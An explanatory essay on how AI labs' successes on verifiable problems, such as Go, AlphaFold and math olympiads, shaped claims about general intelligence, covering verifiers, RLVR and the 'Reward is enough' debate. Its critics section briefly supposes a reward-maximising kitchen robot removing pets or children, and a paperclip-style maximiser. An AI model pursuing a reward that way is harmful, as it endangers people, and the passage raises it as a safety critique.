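# How wins on verifiable problems shaped AI labs' beliefs about generality

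## What makes a problem verifiable, and what "general" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories have won their most famous victories on problems with exact scores. A chess game ends in a win, draw or loss, a predicted protein structure can be compared with the measured one, and an answer in a mathematics competition can be checked against a key. Several laboratories concluded from these victories that they had found a general way of solving problems, or were close to one, and they chose their next projects accordingly. Whether the victories support that conclusion depends on what makes an answer checkable and what "general" means, both of which discussions of AI often leave vague.

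### A Go result, a unit test and a policy memo

A problem is verifiable if a procedure can determine, reliably and with little effort, whether a proposed answer is right or how good it is. Such a procedure is called a verifier.

Go comes close to the ideal. When a game ends, the rules determine the winner, and a short program can apply them. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned from that signal alone. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues scored each finished game +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The score applies to the whole game rather than to individual moves, so a player can blunder and still get +1.

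A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. It takes almost no compute to run, but it can pass wrong code that happens to handle the chosen input, and it can fail correct code. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on work on a set of computer tasks for AI agents called Terminal-Bench, attributes many failures of correct code to task writers who base the tests on their own solution. Some of these tests look for a particular software library that the task never mentioned. Bercovich considers a task verifiable if a program is "all-but-guaranteed" to detect errors and equally sure to accept correct solutions.

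Formal proofs, which mathematicians write in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, meet that standard better than most code does. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes how a tool called Comparator checks a submitted proof. Comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment, confirms that its theorem matches a trusted statement of the problem, restricts the axioms the proof may use, and passes the result to Lean's core checker. Someone still has to make sure that the trusted statement expresses the intended problem.

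Suppose a minister asks for two pages on whether to raise a fuel tax. A program can count the words and confirm that the cited statutes exist, but these checks don't establish whether the advice is good. People can judge that, but they are slow and often disagree. For *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real professional tasks, experts compared work from their own occupations without knowing who or what had produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

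Some aspects of the memo can be checked, so verifiability varies within tasks as well as between them. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied real human choices in seven fields, such as which code a project accepted or which stories readers voted up, and measured how much of the predictable part of those choices a program could capture. The share ranged from 13% to 80%. Written criteria applied by a language model captured a good deal more, at least 85% in law, journalism, code and mathematics. Yet on a mathematics question site, programs that checked correctness barely beat chance at predicting which answer the person asking would accept. Checking whether a proof is valid is easy to automate, but it is a poor way to judge whether the proof gives the explanation someone wanted, and that judgment is not easy to automate.

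*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) expresses the difference between such tasks as a formula. If X is the request and Y is the right output, the reliability ceiling is R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), the fraction of the uncertainty about Y that knowing X removes. The remainder, 1 − R*, has one part that more context could remove and another that no context could, because readers differ about what a right output is. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable when both parts are zero, as in arithmetic or formal proof. A medical diagnosis is "ideally verifiable", since more tests would settle it. Open-ended advice, such as the fuel-tax memo, is unverifiable.

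This scheme covers whether a right answer exists but not how hard it is to recognise. A competition problem has exactly one correct number, but a program cannot check a proposed number without the answer key. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes such problems from coding tasks that come with their own tests. The distinction matters in practice because an answer key is available during training but not when a user brings a new problem.

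### How a verifier turns computing power into performance

If a model solves a certain hard programming problem on 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then 200 attempts will all fail with probability 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. At least one will therefore succeed about 98% of the time, and on average four will. If tests can verify a solution, they can be run on every attempt to find one that passes. This raises the success rate from 2% to about 98% without any further learning by the model. The gain comes entirely from using 200 times the computing power and having a way to recognise a correct solution.

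Without the verifier, nobody knows which four answers are right. A random pick is right 2% of the time, the same as a single attempt. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, which at 2% requires the wrong answers to vary very widely.

A flawed verifier removes much of the benefit of making many attempts. Suppose the tests accept every correct program but also 1% of the wrong ones. If 200 attempts produce about four correct programs, about two wrong ones will also pass, so about 67% of the passing programs are correct. If the tests accept 5% of the wrong programs, that share drops to 29%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore measures a verifier's errors before deciding how far to rely on it and how many attempts to make.

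Assuming independence also overstates how many problems in a set repeated attempts will solve. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is the average success rate and n the number of attempts, is an upper limit, and that real systems fall below it whenever attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, a model that always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the others has an average success rate of 2%, and it still solves only 2% of them after 200 attempts at each.

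Repeated attempts can raise the share of problems a model solves but still leave many unsolved. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software faults from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. One attempt solved 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts, 56% had at least one solution that passed the tests, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. If every fault had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Five attempts per fault with this model also solved more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, at under a third of the cost.

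The same experimenters then tested how well correct answers could be selected without a verifier. On word problems from a benchmark called MATH, a small model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.44% in 10,000. The experimenters tried to pick the correct answer by majority vote and with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score answers where no verifier exists. With the same increase in attempts, the better result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

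### Training on the answers that pass

Sampling hundreds of answers wastes computation and requires a verifier every time. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains the model to be more likely to answer correctly on a single attempt. In RL, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. When the system is a language model and a verifier, such as an answer key or a test suite, provides the reward, the procedure is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced.

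*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a clear example of the loop. At each step, the model R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Simple rules checked final answers in mathematics against a key and ran code against test cases, with a further reward for following a fixed layout. The training program then subtracted the average reward for a question's 16 answers from each answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. It adjusted the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, then moved on to the next questions, for 10,400 steps in all.

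In the 2% example, only 28% of groups of 16 answers contain a correct one. If exactly one answer in a group is correct, it scores about +3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26, which pushes the model strongly toward the correct answer. In groups with no correct answer, every answer earns the same reward for correctness, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. RLVR therefore has to start from a model that already succeeds occasionally. That ability comes from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection.

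In one line, the objective that *Tulu 3* sets out is:

**maximise over θ: E[ v(x, y) − β · KL( π_θ(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) ) ]**

Here x is the question and y is the model's answer. π_θ is the model, treated as a set of probabilities over possible answers, and θ is its adjustable weights. E is the average over questions and the model's answers. The verifier v returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct (10 in *Tulu 3*) and 0 otherwise. π_ref is a reference copy of the model, usually from before this training began, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference. β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is useful because, in *Tulu 3*, models that moved further from the reference usually scored lower on average across a broad set of tests.

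With β at zero and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the objective is the probability that a single attempt passes, as *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) explains. RLVR therefore directly optimizes the 2% in the example, while sampling leaves it unchanged. R1-Zero's single-attempt score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Training required an answer key, but the trained model doesn't need one to reach that score.

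### Three claims inside the word "general"

A general method is a training recipe that works in many domains when run separately in each. A general model is a single trained system that performs well in many domains. Transfer is improvement in one domain caused by training in another. Announcements of AI results easily conflate these three, but none implies the others.

AlphaZero is general as a method, but not in the other two senses. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and almost all the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, an advance on programs that experts had spent decades tuning to one game. But they "trained a separate instance" for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, and that AlphaZero's designers shaped the network's input and output layers by hand for each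 game.

Gato, a later DeepMind system, is a general model. For *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one network with one set of weights on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, stacking blocks with a robot arm and captioning images. It reached at least half of expert performance on more than 450 of them. Training on many tasks did not always help it learn new ones. The researchers held back four tasks, pretrained a smaller version on the rest and then gave it a few demonstrations of each missing task. The pretraining helped on some, such as balancing a simulated pole. It did not help on the Atari game *Boxing*, where a network starting from random weights seemed to do better. Gato is also not a general method for mastering new domains, because it learned its control tasks by imitating records from specialist agents, which had to be trained first.

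Transfer can occur without a general system. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, trained networks on one board game and moved the learned weights to another, matching the parts of each network that represented the same thing, such as the positions of a player's pieces. In several cases the network was useful in the new game without further training. This is transfer in the strict sense, but it was between board games described in the same software format, and it produced neither a broadly capable system nor a method for other kinds of problem.

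Language models make the three claims harder to separate. Pretraining teaches a model to write letters and summarise reports before RLVR begins, so its ability to do so afterwards is not evidence that practice in mathematics improved its letters. To show transfer, an experimenter has to test the same model before and after RLVR on tasks left out of that training. R1-Zero is a warning against assuming transfer, because DeepSeek found its performance limited in writing and open-domain question answering, and added other kinds of training data and reward models to build R1.

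### The main wins, 1997 to 2026

The laboratories based their conclusions mostly on the results in the table. AlphaZero's chess figures come from the 100-game match that Silver and colleagues reported.

| Date | Win | Deciding score |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov | 3½–2½ |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
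| December 2017 | AlphaZero beats Stockfish, a leading chess program | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| April 2019 | OpenAI Five beats OG, the world champions at the video game Dota 2 | 2–0 |
| November 2020 | DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 wins CASP14, a blind test of protein structure prediction | Median accuracy of 92.4 out of 100 |
| July 2024 | DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 28 of 42 points |
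| July 2025 | Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 35 of 42 points each |
| 2026 | AI systems produce computer-checked proofs of research mathematics | Proof checker accepts every step |

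## The view from games: one learner and a reward can produce general intelligence

AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which account for two of the wins in the table, belong to a series of game-playing programs that DeepMind built from 2013 onwards. At most steps the researchers removed some piece of human knowledge, and the programs still got stronger or could play more games. Several of the researchers concluded that a single learner pursuing a reward could acquire the whole range of abilities that people call intelligence, provided its world was rich enough.

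### Atari games and a learner that starts from pixels

In the early 1990s, TD-Gammon reached a superhuman level at backgammon through self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues recall in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that many researchers then decided the method suited only backgammon, perhaps because the dice push a player into new positions.

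Mnih and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, gave the idea a much broader test. Their program, the Deep Q-Network or DQN, saw only the last four screens of an Atari 2600 video game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each joystick action it estimated the total future score, written Q. Correct estimates satisfy this equation:

**Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]**

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the situation that follows. The maximum is over every action a′ available in s′, E is an average over possible outcomes, and γ makes later rewards count less. Training adjusted the network to shrink the gap between the two sides of the equation. The program usually chose the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes chose a random one to keep learning what other actions do.

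Unlike earlier Atari programs, DQN used no hand-designed visual features, and the researchers used the same network design and settings for all seven games they tried. They still supplied the list of joystick actions, a signal that the game had ended, and the exact score. During training, they simplified the score by counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. This let the same settings work for all the games, but it hid the difference between large and small gains. DQN beat earlier learning programs on six of the seven games and an expert human on three.

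In 2015 DeepMind extended the test to 49 games. DQN reached human level, defined as 75% of a professional tester's score, on 29 of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists *Montezuma's Revenge* among the games that stayed difficult. In that game a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring. Random actions almost never earn a point, so the learner has almost nothing to learn from.

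The stated goal was "a single neural network agent" that could learn as many games as possible. In practice, each game had its own training run, and *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a follow-up from DeepMind, says each run took about a week on one graphics processor. The case for generality was based on the method. The follow-up argues that the games look and work so differently that good results across them must come from the learning algorithm, not from tuning.

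### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, relied more on people. In the essay *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder and chief executive Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls that the program first learned plausible moves from games between human experts. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games. It started from random play and went on to win 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Its training still relied on a symmetry specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting the board gives an equivalent position, so every training position could serve as eight. AlphaZero dropped this too, because chess and shogi lack the symmetry.

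AlphaZero trains in a loop that combines a neural network, tree search and self-play. The network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 to +1. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good values so far, or that the search has seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that value to the average for every move along the line. Moves that still look good as the search looks further ahead get the most visits.

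Suppose the network gives a knight move 10%, but the search discovers that it wins a rook and spends 400 of its 800 visits on it. The search probability for that move, π, is then 50%. The program chooses its moves in proportion to π, plays the game to the end and records the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then reduces the following quantity:

**loss = (z − v)² − Σ π · log p + c‖θ‖²**

The squared difference pulls the value estimate toward the actual result. The sum over all the moves pulls the network's 10% toward the search's 50%. The term with c only keeps the network's weights θ small. In the next game, the search starts from better guesses and so reaches better conclusions, which the network then learns. The results of finished games correct any estimates that have drifted.

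Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that people still supplied to AlphaZero. It had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to generate positions during the search, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. Its designers matched the network to the grid of the board, scaled the random exploration to the usual number of legal moves, and set a maximum length for games. With this help, it beat the champion shogi program, Elmo, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In chess, it examined 80,000 positions a second, while the chess program Stockfish examined 70 million.

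Silver and colleagues concluded that a "general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm" could reach superhuman play from scratch in "many challenging domains". Their evidence came from three board games in which two players take turns and both see the full state of the game. It was evidence only that the method was general, because each game had its own training run, ranging from 21 million games of Go to 44 million of chess.

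A random start worked in Go partly because one side wins every game, however badly both play, so the learner sees winning moves from the beginning. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, by contrast, a player moving at random almost never earns a reward.

### MuZero: learning the rules

AlphaZero could plan because it had a perfect simulator of the game, but most real situations have no such simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that replaces the simulator with a learned model. MuZero converts the board or screen into a set of numbers that serves as its internal state. From that state and an imagined action, it predicts the next state and the immediate reward. It also predicts good moves and the likely outcome from each state. The internal state need not resemble the board, as long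 as the predictions are accurate. The search uses only these predictions, with no rules to specify which imagined moves are legal or when the game is over.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a record for the average score across 57 Atari games and beat the previous best program in 42 of them. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that their work might extend to real-world domains that have no perfect simulator.

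MuZero does without the simulator only when it plans. It was trained separately on each game, and for each Atari game the emulator supplied about 20 billion frames, more than ten years of play at the console's 60 frames a second, along with an exact score. The environment also supplied the legal moves for the position MuZero actually faced. Planning helped much less on Atari than in Go. Atari play stopped improving at around 100 simulations, which the researchers attributed to a less accurate learned model.

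### AlphaStar and XLand: two attempts at breadth

In the video game StarCraft II, players command armies in real time and see only part of the map. AlphaStar, which Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2019, reached the top league with each of the game's three races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. For this harder game, its designers returned to training on human games, which AlphaGo Zero had dropped. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human matches, which by itself placed it above 84% of players. It then improved by playing against a league of rivals, some of which trained only to expose its weaknesses. A separate network learned each race, and these networks could play only StarCraft.

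Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) aimed directly for breadth in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. They built XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates both the landscapes and the games. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. At each of the 900 steps in a two-minute game, the software gives a reward of 1 if the goal is met. A single agent received the goal as part of its input and had to work out how to achieve it.

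On tasks held back from training, the final agent scored in 95% of cases, and in every task a person could solve. This is a low bar, because scoring required the goal to hold for at least one of the 900 steps. The agent also played versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had not seen in training. On games the researchers wrote by hand, it earned an average reward of 585, which is at least 65% of the best possible result.

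Stooke and colleagues needed more than plain RL on a fixed set of tasks to produce this agent. They added a program that kept picking tasks neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at its current level, and an early phase that rewarded it for reaching a goal and then undoing it. When they removed these aids, the agent learned nothing meaningful. As in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it rarely reached a reward and so had little to learn from.

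XLand produced evidence of transfer, which DQN and AlphaZero could not because they were trained separately on each game. After about 30 minutes of further training on a new task, XLand's agents often improved greatly, while an agent that started from scratch failed completely. But all these tasks shared the same controls and physics, and their goals were built from the same small set of conditions that software could check.

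### The argument of "Reward is enough"

Two months before the XLand results, four DeepMind researchers turned the experience with games into a general hypothesis. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". The four included David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on RL and is also known for the essay "The Bitter Lesson".

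They argue that in a rich environment, an agent cannot collect much reward without many abilities. A squirrel that only seeks to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, plan where to store them, remember the places and mislead thieves. The argument applies to almost any reward. Even +1 for each round pebble might be enough, they suggest, because the agent could collect more pebbles by learning to navigate, use vehicles, persuade people to help or build a company. They also conjecture that agents that learn by trial and error can become good enough at collecting reward to develop such abilities in practice. If so, RL offers a complete path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can pursue a wide variety of goals as flexibly as people do.

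On this account, a single life in a rich world contains so many subgoals that maximising one reward over it would already require general intelligence. An agent could therefore be general without moving between separate tasks. This hypothesis predicts a general model, whereas the evidence from board games was about a general method.

AlphaZero is the leading example. Go researchers had long treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero was trained only to win, and it learned all of these together. In chess, the same method produced different abilities, such as keeping pieces mobile. Silver and colleagues conclude that "maximising wins proved to be enough, in a simple environment such as Go". They argue that richer environments could yield further abilities, and perhaps eventually all those associated with intelligence.

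The Go result supports part of this. Training on the final score alone produced many skills that nobody had specified, and before AlphaGo Zero one could reasonably doubt that it would. The result is much weaker evidence about richer environments, because they differ from Go in other ways too. AlphaZero played its 21 million games of Go in 34 hours. If one attempt at a real task takes a day, 21 million attempts in a row would take over 57,000 years. Self-play also gave AlphaZero an equally strong opponent at every stage, which a kitchen or a hospital does not provide, and the rules scored every game without error. Any of these conditions may have made a single reward sufficient. Chess, shogi and Go share all of them, so success in the three games does not show which ones matter.

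Silver and colleagues concede that their examples are "far narrower in scope" than the environments that animals face, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need. They reply that a learner can draw on more than the reward itself, for instance by predicting what it will observe next or watching other agents. That may well be right, but MuZero, which learns by prediction, still needed billions of frames.

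### The critics and the best replies

The philosopher Patricia Churchland, quoted in TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists*, was less harsh on the paper than some other readers and tended to see it as a milestone. Her main reservation was that animals take great risks for their young and their mates, so the reward would have to cover "me-and-mine".

Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, objects in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the argument is circular, because Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then use reward to explain intelligence. The hypothesis isn't empty, though, because it also predicts that agents will develop particular abilities, such as language, without being trained specifically to have them. That prediction could be false, since an agent might find a way to earn high reward without language.

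Roitblat's stronger objection is that reward only selects among actions that already exist. People supplied AlphaZero with the possible moves, the turn-taking, the board as input and the tree search. Roitblat sees no evidence that the program could learn even Monopoly or Parcheesi. On this view, general intelligence is mostly the work of turning an unstructured situation into a problem with defined moves and inputs, and AlphaZero's designers did that work.

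Work on games answers part of this objection. TD-Gammon had already mastered a dice game by RL, and MuZero searched without being given the rules. A list of legal moves also isn't a strategy. Any player could have made AlphaGo's Move 37 in its second game against Lee, yet commentators took it for a mistake before it proved decisive. One reader of Roitblat's article replied that brains also start with built-in structure, which evolution produced by rewarding survival and reproduction. That reply supports the hypothesis as an account of nature, but it is less useful to an engineer because evolution took an enormous number of lives.

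*Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023) objects to expressing a goal as a single number. Agents usually have several conflicting aims, and a weighted sum of those aims can miss the best compromise. For example, a delivery robot might have three ways of working, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. If speed has weight w and safety 1 − w, the balanced option always scores 4, while the better of the two extremes scores at least 5. So no weights select the balanced option, even though an owner who doesn't want either aim neglected would prefer it.

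A single reward could be the lower of the two scores instead of a weighted sum, and the robot would then choose (4, 4). The remaining objection is that a robot trained on one fixed number may have to learn again when its owner's priorities change, while one that has learned about speed and safety separately can adapt. Silver and colleagues think an agent could develop such abilities on its own, and Vamplew and colleagues answer that building them in is more practical.

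Vamplew and colleagues also object on safety grounds, and they consider this objection far more important. The pebble collector resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips uses up everything that people value. This is a reason not to build such an agent before anyone knows how to specify a safe reward. It doesn't count against the claim that reward can produce intelligence and, if anything, depends on that claim.

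*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) raises the same worry with an example from the original paper, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. Silver and colleagues expect the robot to learn to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov, an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, points out that it could also get rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. Someone has to rule this out in advance, because the robot cannot be allowed to learn by trial and error that it must not kill. Silver and colleagues allow for a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen, but an inspection would come too late to prevent some mistakes. This difficulty did not arise in Go, because AlphaZero's designers set the probability of every illegal move to zero and no legal move could hurt anyone.

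Two of Glukhov's other points have held up less well. Glukhov compares AlphaZero to a set of matchboxes that learns a six-pawn game by adjusting the odds of each move, and argues that the two differ only in quantity. But the matchboxes need an entry for every position, and Go has about 10^170 positions, so AlphaZero must play well in positions that never came up in training. Glukhov also held that optimising a reward could not produce an invention such as an efficient error-correcting code. Hassabis reports that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for programs that score well, has since found a new way to multiply matrices. This counters the claim about optimisation but doesn't show that reward alone is enough, because AlphaEvolve relies on language models that first learned from human text and code.

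### What language models changed

Language models challenged this view because they gained their breadth by predicting human text, with no reward and no environment to act in. *Reward is enough* acknowledged their progress but expected it to run into limits. It argued that a fixed collection of data mostly helps with problems that the data already largely solve, and that a learner that imitates people may never go beyond what people do. Results in Go supported this argument, since AlphaGo Zero had surpassed AlphaGo without training on human games. But the evidence on breadth favoured pretrained language models, which could write, translate and program, while XLand's agent, which learned without human data, worked in a world of coloured blocks.

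*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) restates Silver and Sutton's belief. They argue that high-quality human data is running out and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. They want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate, an exam result or carbon dioxide levels. Another neural network would choose and combine these measurements to fit what the user wants, and would change the reward when the user showed concern. This partly answers the objection about pebbles and paperclips, and it moves away from the earlier suggestion that almost any reward would be enough.

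In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued more bluntly that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that it has no goal that would make one answer better than another. This criticism applies more to pretraining than to the training that now follows it. R1-Zero began with human text, but its later gains in mathematics came from trial and error with a reward for correct answers. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company betting on RL from experience.

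DeepMind itself chose a mixture. Hassabis writes that with the win in Seoul it became clear that the technology was ready for science, and the laboratory turned to protein structure with AlphaFold. AlphaProof later applied AlphaZero's methods to formal proofs. Like the Go programs, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve search an enormous space of candidates, which a verifier scores. But Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and looks for generality to Gemini, the company's large model of text, images, audio, video and code. He thinks that combining Gemini with AlphaGo's search and planning and with specialised tools will be critical for AGI. In this 2026 plan, a model trained on human data supplies the language and much of the breadth, whereas in 2021 Silver and colleagues had hoped that reward would produce language along with everything else.

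DeepMind's work on games has changed in the same way. SIMA 2, an agent that acts in several 3D game worlds, is built on Gemini. The games researcher Julian Togelius called it an interesting result because earlier attempts to train systems on multiple games had not succeeded (quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*). That slightly understates the earlier work, since Gato and XLand had partial success.

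Hassabis also says that a truly creative system would have to go beyond Move 37 and invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. AlphaZero could learn to win at Go because the rules determine who has won. A system that tried to invent such a game would need some other source of reward, since no comparable rule determines whether a new game is elegant.

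## The view from protein folding: pick scientific problems that have a clear score

After Go, DeepMind took up a problem that biologists had worked on for half a century. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its function in the body depends heavily on that shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape of a single protein can take months or years, so they wanted to calculate it from the order. For over two decades before DeepMind entered, they had run a contest for such calculations, in which they kept the measured shapes secret and gave each entry a numerical score. Hassabis concluded from AlphaFold's success in the contest that AI is ready for scientific problems that resemble Go in a few specific ways, which is a more practical conclusion than the one in *Reward is enough*.

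### How CASP scores a predicted shape

In the early 1990s, several research groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods worked much less well in practice. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain that some of these groups may have "predicted" structures they already knew. To rule this out, John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994, and it has taken place every two years since.

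Experimental laboratories tell CASP's organisers about structures they have just solved or are about to solve. The organisers release only the amino-acid sequences, and competitors typically have three weeks to return their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, knowing each team only by a number. Assessors cannot compete in the parts they judge, under the rules for the latest round (CASP, 2026). CASP also requires the laboratories to keep their data out of papers, preprints and conference material until the predictions are in.

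The main score is the global distance test total score, or GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its true position. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The score is:

**GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4**

P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 Å of their true positions, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and a prediction puts 60 of the atoms within 1 Å, 80 within 2 Å, 90 within 4 Å and 98 within 8 Å. The prediction's score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82.

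Suppose another prediction gets half the protein exactly right but puts the other half 30 Å out of place. All four percentages are 50, so it scores 50. A more familiar measure, the root-mean-square deviation, squares each error before averaging. With the same overlay, it would give about 21 Å, which wouldn't show that half the structure was perfect. Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 round, say that a prediction with a GDT_TS of about 20 is largely random, while a score of about 50 means the overall fold is right. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

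GDT_TS is a good verifier for a narrow question. It leaves out most of a protein's atoms and treats an error of 0.2 Å the same as one of 0.9 Å. It also requires the measured structure, so nobody can compute it for a protein whose structure is unknown.

### AlphaFold's two wins

Overall progress at CASP nearly stopped between 2002 and 2016. DeepMind first entered in 2018, at CASP13, and won. The CASP13 figures in the table, from *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, are summed z-scores. A z-score measures, in standard deviations, how far a prediction is above the average entry for the same protein, and the organisers add these up over many proteins. The summed score for CASP14, in 2020, comes from *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, and the typical error comes from *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

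| Round | Measure | AlphaFold | Next group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP13 (2018) | Summed score, proteins with no known relative to copy | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| CASP13 (2018) | Summed score, including some easier proteins | 68.3 | 48.2 |
| CASP14 (2020) | Summed score | 244.0 | 92.1 |
| CASP14 (2020) | Median error in the protein's backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |

The 2018 win was less decisive than it looks from the summed scores. AlphaFold made the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins, and other leading groups were using deep learning too. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4. Even on the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next-best predictions scored below 60.

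The results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the unidentified group was either close to solving the folding problem or had "cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues could check using a protein from a heat-loving microbe. They had X-ray data for it but had failed for almost a decade to turn the data into a structure, so nobody could have leaked the answer. They solved the structure readily using AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point.

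The accuracy also held up outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 protein chains that had no close relative in its training data and whose structures biologists had published after the cut-off for that data. The median error was 1.46 Å. This is good evidence that the CASP score measured a real ability to predict the structures of new proteins, but not that the ability extended to other problems.

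### Hassabis's three conditions

In the slides for his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) gives three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI. The problem should have a "massive combinatorial search space", meaning far too many possible answers to try them all. It should also have a "clear objective function (metric) to optimise against" and "either lots of data and/or an accurate and efficient simulator".

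Go meets all three, and so does protein structure. By one estimate that Hassabis cites, a typical protein could take about 10^300 shapes. But proteins fold within milliseconds, so they cannot be trying every shape. Hassabis infers that something in the physics guides them, which gives a learning system a pattern to find. Predictions can be scored against measured structures, and biologists had collected about 170,000 of these in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

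In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Hassabis described AlphaGo and its successors as "optimization programs" that can pursue a goal such as winning a game or making a drug more effective. He makes the same comparison in his Nobel lecture. A system learns a model of its problem from data or simulation, then uses the model to guide a search towards a better score. Hassabis calls this "a very general solution" and conjectures that an ordinary computer can efficiently learn any pattern found in nature.

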